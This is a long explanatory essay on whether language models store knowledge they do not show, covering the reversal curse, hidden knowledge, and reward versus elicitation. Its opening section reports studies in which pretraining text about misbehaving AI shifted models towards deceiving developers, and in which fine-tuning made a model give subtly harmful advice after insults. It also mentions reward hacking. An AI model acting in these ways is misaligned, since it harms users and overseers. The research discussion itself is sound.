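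AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that such effects require very prominent documents and little further post-training. The group publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, so it has an interest in the question, but its criticism is fair. Hu and colleagues themselves call their work preliminary and warn that putting all the documents at the end of pretraining made them artificially prominent.

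In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most text about AI from one model's training data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the base models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers. Some questions involved situations similar to those in the synthetic documents. The rest came from textbooks and involved situations unlike those in the documents.

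| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the model chose well even in situations its documents had not covered, so it had not just memorized the answers. The third row is much weaker evidence. A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers tried both orders. A score of 51% therefore does not show a leaning towards bad behaviour.

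Part of the effect survived post-training on worked examples and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. The simple idea that models copy their training text does not predict this. A forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards the rates they had before post-training.

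Tice and colleagues list several limits. The questions offered only a simple choice between two actions, the budget allowed only one training run for each mixture of text, and the post-training did not include reinforcement learning on checkable problems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) partly addressed these limits. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained copies of it on about 340 million tokens from the same synthetic documents. They then trained the models to reason, partly by reinforcement learning, but deliberately left out safety training.

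On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about bad behaviour did about as well as the one that had read about good behaviour, and both did better than a model that had read neither. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, all three did about equally well. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make misbehaviour more prominent as a subject, which helps the model learn good behaviour later.

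The timing of the text may matter as well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that adding text about the desired character from the first token worked best on two of its measures. Tice and colleagues got almost the same benefit from adding their documents only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, their models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models before fine-tuning on documents about a written statement of how the models should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which statement their documents described.

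Text about people can have similar effects, at least in fine-tuning. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, a finished OpenAI model, on 6,000 stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with insults. The tests included situations that were not in the stories.

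The experiments give good evidence that text can teach a model how to behave, but the size of the effect in finished systems is uncertain. The clearest results come from simple choices or from text that researchers designed to be prominent, while OpenAI's negative results come from a setting closer to commercial practice.

### Whether imitation gives a model goals

A model that imitates people who have goals might not acquire goals of its own. Sutton's argument that prediction is not a goal suggests this, and so does the behaviour of base models. Given the transcript of a negotiation, a base model will write the seller's next offer, asking for a high price, and then the buyer's reply, asking for a low one. Someone who wanted a high price would not argue so readily for the buyer.

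On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and the goals belong to the characters. The Persona Selection Model, a recent version of this idea, adds that post-training selects one of them, the assistant. The results of Tice and colleagues fit this view well. Tice and colleagues designed their questions to measure a model's predictions of how an AI assistant will behave, so their documents may have changed the model's predictions about a character without giving the model any goals.

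*Story Imprinting* is harder to reconcile with the simulation view. The paper says its results may conflict with the Persona Selection Model, because the assistant took on traits from characters who were all human. In one experiment, the characters' body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, though they never said so and always gave good advice. After training on these stories, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often, which looks more like a preference than a copied phrase. But the researchers measured this by asking the assistant to choose between two tasks, and the assistant is itself a character, so a supporter of the simulation view can say that only the character changed.

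If the simulation view is right, the claim that pretraining teaches ways of acting still holds, because it doesn't depend on whose goals the actions serve. A model that can bargain for either side has learned to bargain, and if someone sends its offers to a real buyer, the buyer will reply. The objection to the phrase "a map without a response" still holds for the same reason.

Copying goal-directed text does not supply the missing drive. A hungry rat remains hungry when the experimenter moves it to a different maze. In a story about a burglar who finds the door locked, a base model may well write that he tries the window, so the burglar's aim affects the output. But that aim no longer affects the output once the story ends and a recipe begins.

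Post-training makes the difference between the character's aims and the model's aims less clear, because it brings out much the same character in almost every conversation. If that character consistently tried to avoid being switched off, people would face the same problem whether the aim belonged to the character or to the model.

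## Knowledge that models store but do not show

A model may have stored knowledge that its text does not show, regardless of whose goals the text serves. This is the dissociation claim applied to language models. Researchers can test it much as psychologists tested it in rats, by changing the conditions after training without supplying the knowledge.

Suppose a model has read in training that Marta Lindqvist is the harbourmaster of Skell, but gives a wrong answer when someone asks who the harbourmaster of Skell is. There are three possible reasons:

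- The model never stored the fact, so no change of conditions will bring it out.
- The model stored the fact but can use it only with the right cue, such as a sentence that begins with Marta's name.
- The model stored the fact and will give the right answer after further training, even if that training never mentions Marta.

The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so researchers need a further test to find out which explanation is right.

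### The reversal curse

An early and much-discussed example comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts about invented people. In one set of facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another the description came first. Each set contained 30 facts in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

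| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The reverse scores are no better than guessing. A model can have partial knowledge and still answer wrongly, so the researchers also compared the probabilities it gave to the correct name and to a random one, and found no detectable difference. Yet language models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

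Next-token training explains how this can happen. When the model reads the sentence about Daphne, the training program raises the probability of the description given the name. It does nothing directly to the probability of the name given the description, although Bayes' rule links the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, and the description has a probability of 0.001 after each of them. If training raises that probability to 0.9 for Daphne alone, a learner with consistent probabilities should raise the probability of Daphne given the description from 0.001 to 0.47. GPT-3 showed no such increase, so it evidently computes the two probabilities in ways that training can change separately.

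The reversal failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learned by filling gaps in text. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversals. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not remove the problem, because so many facts are rare.

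Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time. Given those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

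Whether GPT-3 had stored the fact about Daphne depends on what counts as the fact. It had stored something that a prompt with her name could retrieve, but there is no sign that it had stored anything that a prompt with the description could.

### Tests of untrained tasks

Lampinen and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) treat the reversal curse as one case of a general failure. In their formal sketch, a training example consists of an input x, a task cue t and the correct output f(x, t). The input might be "Plato taught Aristotle", the cue "Who did Plato teach?" and the output "Aristotle". The same input could also go with a different cue t′, such as "Who taught Aristotle?", and the model has learned from other examples how to answer questions of this kind.

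They predict these results after training on x with t:

| Question | With "Plato taught Aristotle" in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (trained) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (untrained) | Correct | Usually wrong |

If the model answers the trained question without help, it must have stored the fact. If it answers the untrained question with the fact in the prompt, it must be able to reverse such facts. If it then fails the untrained question without the fact in the prompt, it has both the fact and the skill but does not combine them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this happens because training on one question does not push the parameters to store the fact in a form that can be used to answer the other, even if the model could predict that someone might ask it.

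One of their tests uses 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into symbols from a set of 128. The researchers trained the model on the full definition of every codebook and on many encoded messages. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of all the messages but not out of the definitions. After training, the model could reproduce the definitions. It could also encode the omitted symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but without the definition it scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols.

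Another test used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse. If dax are fiercer than fep, for example, then fep are meeker than dax. The model was trained on 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse, but it again scored close to zero on the remaining 200 reversals. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-3 experiment because the model had thousands of examples from which it could have learned that such facts can always be reversed.

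The test closest to Tolman's is a simulated maze, or gridworld, containing 20 objects. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch around itself and has to reach whichever object the cue specifies. During training, 15 objects in each maze served as goals and the other five never did, though the agent passed them many times. Some agents learned by reinforcement and others by copying the best routes. All of them also had to learn to reproduce what they saw, so they could not ignore the five objects during training. They were still much worse at reaching these objects than at reaching the trained goals. Their scores were not close to zero, but an agent can sometimes find an object by wandering.

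### Putting the past episode back in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues then supplied the relevant past experience again, during both training and testing. For the question about Aristotle, they would add "Plato taught Aristotle" to the prompt, usually among irrelevant documents. They call this oracle retrieval because the researchers choose what to retrieve, so the system does not have to search for it.

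With this help, the models did very well on the untrained codebook symbols and the held-out reversals. The maze agents also improved, but still did much worse with untrained goals than with trained ones. Adding only irrelevant documents did not help with the reversals, so longer or more varied prompts alone do not explain the improvement.

The models also had to be trained to use information in their context. Some of the ordinary training documents contained both a fact and its reverse, or both a definition and a message encoded with it. When the researchers left these documents out, scores with retrieval fell to about 12% on the reversals and about 6% on the codebooks.

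Oracle retrieval supplies the information a second time, so it does not bring out knowledge from the model's parameters. It is like letting a rat look round the maze again just before it chooses. The evidence that the model had stored the codebooks is that it could recite them unaided. The codebook result is therefore an example of knowledge that is usable only with the right cue, since the model gives a symbol's translation when asked for the definition but not when the symbol appears in a message.

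### How far the failures generalize

Lampinen and colleagues contrast their models with rats that rush to food or water once they need it. The animal record is less tidy than this suggests. Spence and Lippitt's sated rats only had to choose between two arms, and they chose the correct one more often than the wrong one, whereas the reversal test requires one answer out of 1,000. A slight preference for the right answer would be visible in the rats' choices but not in the models' scores. (GPT-3 showed no such preference, but it had learned far fewer facts.)

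Answering a reversed question also requires an inference, so it is more like finding a shortcut than remembering which arm of the maze holds the water. Animals often fail to find shortcuts too, as repetitions of the sunburst experiment showed.

Lampinen and colleagues define latent learning more broadly than Tolman did, so their definition includes failures not caused by a missing incentive, such as a model's inability to name Aristotle's teacher.

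The experiments are also small and artificial. Most of the models had about 12 layers, and the researchers trained them from scratch on invented symbols and facts. A commercial model's training text presents many facts in several forms and alongside related ones, which can change the results. In a further test, the training text used more natural sentences and contained strong associations, like those that would let a model infer that eagles have wings because other birds do. The ordinary models then answered even reversed questions fairly well, choosing from 64 options, but their scores dropped when the researchers weakened these associations.

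Xiong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they did not test latent learning in Tolman's sense, because their models' learning showed immediately. Average maths scores rose for all six models during the unrewarded phase, in one case from 9.4% to 22.3%. Once rewards began, the models ended up 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models that had received rewards from the start. The largest of these leads came mostly from five extra correct answers on two short tests.

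The paper's mathematical explanation is more relevant to the dissociation claim. It assumes that the tokens the model has come to favour more than a reference model does are already the more useful ones. If so, unrewarded practice strengthens good tendencies the model had before the experiment rather than teaching it new mathematics.

### Biographies that later training cannot unlock

Neither study tests whether later training can lead a model to show facts it stored during pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and pretrained small models on short biographies of them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning included nothing about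 the second half, so any knowledge of them had to come from the biographies.

The results depended on how the biographies presented the facts:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

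The models trained on one biography per person memorized the text, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Still, fine-tuning could not teach them to answer questions about those facts. More than half of their 9.7% accuracy on the questions came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. A larger model trained on all the biographies 1,350 times also failed.

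To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe applied just after the name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. Accuracy stayed about that low until the token just before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, as if it had stored "the person born on this date, who studied this subject at this university, works at this company". A question that gives only the name leaves out most of that information. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe identified the employer almost every time right after the name.

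Later training therefore made the facts usable only if pretraining had linked them to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li also avoided the problem by mixing questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining. Even with one biography per person, the model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It seemed to learn facts from the questions first and only then connect them with the biographies, which they compare to studying to pass a test. Varied biographies of some people also helped models answer questions about people with only one biography.

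We should be cautious about saying that a model "has" a fact because the fact was in its training text, or even because the model can recite the sentence. Whether a model can use knowledge later depends on the form in which that knowledge first appeared in training, which complicates the comparison with rats. Something similar may be true of rats, which seem to benefit more from some kinds of exploration than from others.

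Varying the wording of a fact does not solve the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues trained models on 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, and the models still failed on reversed questions. They report that Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the reversal curse in models trained from scratch.

### Combining facts from separate documents

Other experiments suggest that models can use a fact in a task they did not learn it for. Lampinen and colleagues discuss one in which a model's training documents included separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to reply as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. They suggest that associations from the company to the chatbot to the language may be enough to produce this result. They also note that success rates in such experiments are usually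 low.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) is harder for them to explain. In its five tasks, the fine-tuning examples only implied some piece of information. After training, the models could state this information directly and use it in other tasks, without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the training examples in the prompt did not, the reverse of the pattern in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

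The two sets of results may be compatible because they differ in whether the tested knowledge was useful during training. Suppose a model trains on thousands of restaurant bills, each of which includes an unlisted 7% service charge. Working out the charge helps the model predict the total on every bill, so training favors parameter changes that capture it. If the model can later state that the restaurant adds 7%, that knowledge was already relevant to its training task. By contrast, knowing how to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" does not help a model predict the last word of "Plato taught Aristotle". Under Lampinen and colleagues' definition, only the second case tests latent learning.

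This explanation does not cover every case. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples of behaviour they are given later. The model learns the facts before it sees the examples that make them useful, much as a rat passes the water before it is thirsty. Similarly, the documents about reward hacking contained only claims about Claude but changed what the models did.

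Models therefore do sometimes put stored facts to new uses. They fail most clearly with facts that have no helpful associations and appear in only one form. Descriptions of how someone behaves seem to transfer more easily, perhaps because ordinary text often describes a character and then shows the character behaving that way.

### Answers that models contain but do not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that are present inside a model but missing from its answers. They define a model's knowledge of a question by how well it ranks possible answers. Every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

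K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model will write the answer, or internal, from a probe that reads the model's activity. If an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It is easy to get wrong because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The list of candidates had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, so there were eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 model gave these results:

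| Scoring method | K |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2/8 |
| Probability of saying that the answer is true | 5/8 |
| Probe | 8/8 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Much of Llama's knowledge showed when the researchers asked it whether a given answer was true, because it could recognize correct answers that it was unlikely to produce.

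The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong, and the researchers then added the correct answer to the sampled answers. In 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that models store more than they express, but the 9% figure calls for caution. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers directly. However, the correct answer in these cases was the only one the model had not written, and it might have stood out for some unrelated reason. The experiment also covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book.

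Even if the probe is completely reliable, its result differs from Tolman's because his rats revealed their knowledge by turning the right way. If an experimenter could detect the route only by recording from a rat's brain, and the rat never used it, the recording would show that the rat had stored the route but not that it could act on it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) comes closer to the behavioural test. It examines 13 models and separates facts that a model has not encoded from facts that it has encoded but cannot recall. By this measure, leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they reasoned first. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models, because size improved encoding more than recall.

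The models had the most trouble with obscure facts and with questions that required recalling a fact in the less convenient direction. Direction therefore still matters in recent models, though it is more an obstacle to recall than a sign that the fact is missing. This does not refute the original reversal experiments, because they controlled the training text so that the model saw each fact in only one order, and nobody did this for GPT-5.

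### The closest counterpart to the rat

The sated rats at Iowa turned towards the water once they were thirsty, although they had learned nothing new about the maze. The closest counterpart in a language model is a stored fact that becomes usable with the right cue, as long as the cue doesn't contain the answer. Reasoning before answering is the best example, because it changes no parameters and adds no outside information, yet recovers facts that the model would otherwise miss.

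But a model's knowledge stays hidden for a different reason than the rat's. A sated rat could presumably have gone to the water at any time, but had no reason to until it was thirsty. A model still fails when asked a direct question, which gives it as much reason to answer as it will ever have. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue, which is a failure of access rather than motivation. Reasoning helps by giving the model more opportunity to find the fact.

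Facts that a model can state only after further training are more like the knowledge of Blodgett's late-fed rats, whose first meal in the maze did not teach them the route. Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning taught the models how to answer questions without teaching them anything about the people in the test. However, the rats needed only one meal, while the models were fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people.

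Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is the clearest evidence that next-token pretraining alone can give a model usable knowledge it does not yet show, because they controlled everything the model read. They fine-tuned the model on worked examples without any reward, so we cannot learn from this experiment how reward affects stored knowledge.

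## Whether reward teaches a model or only brings out what it has

To test the claim that reward only brings out what a model has already learned, researchers have to compare models before and after training with reward. They mostly use maths and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. If a model solves 20% of a set of problems before this training and 60% afterwards, the reward may have taught it new solutions, or it may have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

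### Success over many attempts

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on its first try, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is about 99%. Reward could raise its first-attempt success rate from 2% to 90% without adding any solution it couldn't already produce.

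When researchers average pass@k over several problems, a model can even look worse after reward training. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model is now far more useful to someone who asks once, but it no longer solves problem B at all.

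A learner that succeeds at least once in many attempts may just have been lucky. Tolman and Honzik's maze had fourteen T-shaped units, so a rat that chose every turn at random would make a perfect run about once in 16,384 tries. Over 75,000 runs, it would have a 99% chance of at least one perfect run without knowing anything about the maze. No particular probability marks the point where an ability stops counting as stored, so the useful comparison is with a learner that lacks the knowledge. Random typing would practically never produce a working program of several hundred tokens, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts must have stored much of what it needs. But if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, pure guessing has about a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

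### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reward training. For maths, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the maths benchmarks as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

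The gap also grew during training. In one run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could have produced this pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The figure for the reward-trained model was 23 out of 25. On a harder competition, AIME 2024, it was five out of six clear cases for the base model and four out of six for the reward-trained one. These numbers are small, but programming problems showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. (The programming comparisons started from models that had already been through some post-training.)

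Yue and colleagues also found that the reward-trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the solutions the base model was most likely to write itself. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger system, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. This can happen because instructive feedback, such as a teacher's text, may contain a step that the student would never have tried, whereas evaluative feedback, such as reward, can only favour steps that the student has already taken.

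These results support part of the reward-as-performance claim, since most of the solutions were available before the reward, but they count against its strict form. If a model can no longer solve a problem in 256 attempts, reward has either erased something or made it much harder to reach. Yue and colleagues made the reward-trained model's output as varied as the base model's, which recovered only part of the loss. Pass@k cannot show whether the remaining solutions were erased or are only harder to reach. If a rat has run left for food all week, an experimenter can make it thirsty to find out whether it still knows that there is water on the right. The nearest test for a model would be to look for a prompt that brings the lost solutions back.

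### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reward training would change the result. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, argues that long training makes some problems solvable that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, and argues for training with a graded sequence of problems.

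Arithmetic shows how a graded sequence could do this. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for finished solutions. If developers start with one-step problems, reward can raise the success rate for each step to, say, 95%. The model then completes all ten steps about 60% of the time.

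By any realistic pass@k measure, the model has gained an ability. But it could already perform every step before the reward, so someone who counts steps would say that reward only made existing abilities more reliable. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* describes a controlled setting suited to this question. Each training example contains a single elementary operation, and the researchers control pretraining, so they can study which longer strategies the reward later selects and consolidates.

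The effect of reward also depends heavily on how far pretraining has gone. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took publicly released copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, saved at different points in pretraining, and rewarded them for correct answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. A copy trained on 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 points on average after 500 steps. One trained on 3,896 billion tokens rose from 2.5% to an average of 82%.

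The score before reward was a poor predictor of the gain. Two copies both started at 3.5%, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the other's best reached 55%. This resembles the maze experiments, in which rats with different experience could run equally badly until food appeared. However, the models needed hundreds of steps of reward for correct answers and could have learned some arithmetic from it. Mao and colleagues leave pass@k to future work, so it is unclear how often the copy that reached 55% would have succeeded if it had tried many times.

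### Tolman's effect without a reward

Xiong and colleagues claim to have found latent learning in post-training rather than pretraining, but their experiment does test whether a model can improve by practising without reward.

Xiong and colleagues started from GRPO, a standard reward-training method. The model writes several answers to each question, and an automatic check scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For the unrewarded phase, they set every advantage to 1, so training pushed the model towards every answer it had written, right or wrong. Average maths scores still rose by 2.4 to 12.9 points across six models.

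This is surprising, because the pushes should cancel out. With the policy gradient from the teaspoon example and a constant advantage of 1, the average change is

Σₐ p(a) × ∇log p(a) = Σₐ ∇p(a) = ∇Σₐ p(a) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. In the teaspoon example, the model samples "saucer" 15% of the time, which raises its logit by 0.85 each time. In the other 85% of attempts, the logit falls by 0.15. Weighted by how often they happen, the rise and the fall are both 0.1275, so on average nothing changes. In pretraining the changes do not cancel, because the text, not the model, determines the next token.

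#### What could have raised the scores

One term survives the cancellation. The published training formula divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, so the average change becomes

∇ (average of 1/length)

Rewarding the model for short answers would produce exactly this change. A 200-token answer would earn 0.005 and an 800-token answer 0.00125, so the supposedly reward-free phase contained a small hidden reward for brevity. Shorter answers could easily score better, since the researchers limited answers to 3,072 tokens in training, and an answer cut off before its conclusion gets no credit. Their proof drops the division by length as an irrelevant constant, although length varies from one answer to the next.

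Clipping is another possible cause. A training program may update the model several times on the same batch of answers, and clipping stops it from raising a token's probability too far in one batch. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is not held back because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens much more than common ones, and over many batches it could make the model more consistent in what it already tends to do. If the model is usually right, this raises its score without teaching it any mathematics.

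Chance may also have contributed. The model wrote only four answers per question, so the updates did not cancel exactly, and its scores would have drifted. The main results give the best average score for each model. If a score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent measurements should be about 3 points above the true average. The three Qwen models gained between 2.4 and 3.0 points, so picking the best score could account for much of their improvement, but it could not produce a gain of 12.9.

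#### Low baselines and boxed answers

That largest gain came from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which had a suspiciously low starting score. It started at 23.0% on GSM8K, below the 26.8% of a Llama model with only 1 billion. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it started at 18.6%, while another team measured the same model at 36.8% before any extra training. The unrewarded phase raised its MATH-500 score to 26.8%, still well below the other team's starting score.

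Answer format is a likely reason. The training prompts for the Qwen models included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using standard mathematical markup, but the prompts for the Llama models specified no format. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose by 41.4 points during the unrewarded phase, while the Qwen models' scores changed by less than one point. The Llama model may have been able to solve many of these problems from the start but written its answers where the scoring program did not find them.

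*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Lyu generated answers with publicly released models from before and after reward training, then scored them twice, once with a common scoring program and once with a program that accepts an answer either in the box or in the text. For one Qwen model on a set of science questions, the gain shrank from 30.6 points to 9.8 with the second program. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in answer format, or 77% when other language models read the answers instead.

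But Lyu found almost no such effect on ordinary maths problems, where both versions nearly always used the box, or in a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters. His results therefore do not cast doubt on every gain from reward, but they make format a likely explanation for the Llama models' gains, because nobody had told those models where to put their answers.

The results on using apps and websites fit the same suspicion. On one benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter vision model's accuracy at choosing the right type of action rose from 38.3% to 67.3% after the unrewarded phase, but its rate of fully correct steps rose only from 27.3% to 31.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got slightly worse on others.

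#### The theorem and the later lead

Xiong and colleagues' proof that unrewarded practice should help gives the new probability of each token as

p_new(a) = min[(1 + ε) × p_now(a), τ × p_ref(a)]

Here p_now is the current model's probability, p_ref is a fixed reference model's probability, ε is the clipping limit, and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof assumes that the more useful a token is, the more the current model favours it compared with the reference. If the two models are the same, as they usually are when training begins, the formula gives no change.

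Now suppose the model has moved away from the reference. There are two possible tokens, one useful and one useless. The reference gives the useful token a probability of 0.5, the current model gives it 0.6, and ε is 0.2. The assumption holds, and the formula gives the useful token 0.52, which is better than the reference but worse than the current model. This contradicts the appendix's claim that the update also improves on the current model. The formula pulls the model back towards the reference, so it cannot explain how practice would keep making a model better.

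Once rewards began, the models that had first trained without them scored slightly higher than models rewarded throughout, but such leads are fragile. The smallest was 0.4 points, for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored lower than the version rewarded throughout on three of the six tests. Its lead depended on two extra correct answers on each of two short competitions. If both phases ran for the 500 steps given in the settings, the models with an unrewarded phase also had twice as much training as those rewarded throughout.

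### Gains from random rewards

Before Xiong and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also improved a model without telling it which answers were right, by assigning rewards at random during training. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was specialized in mathematics. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so the average push is again zero. Even the hidden reward for brevity disappears, because every answer is equally likely to get a positive advantage. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must come from somewhere else, so these experiments are a useful test of elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model already has.

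#### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues think that clipping amplifies habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with maths problems. Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that when researchers gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

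*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the explanation is the model's strength rather than clipping. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so fewer are rewarded by chance and the random rewards do less damage.

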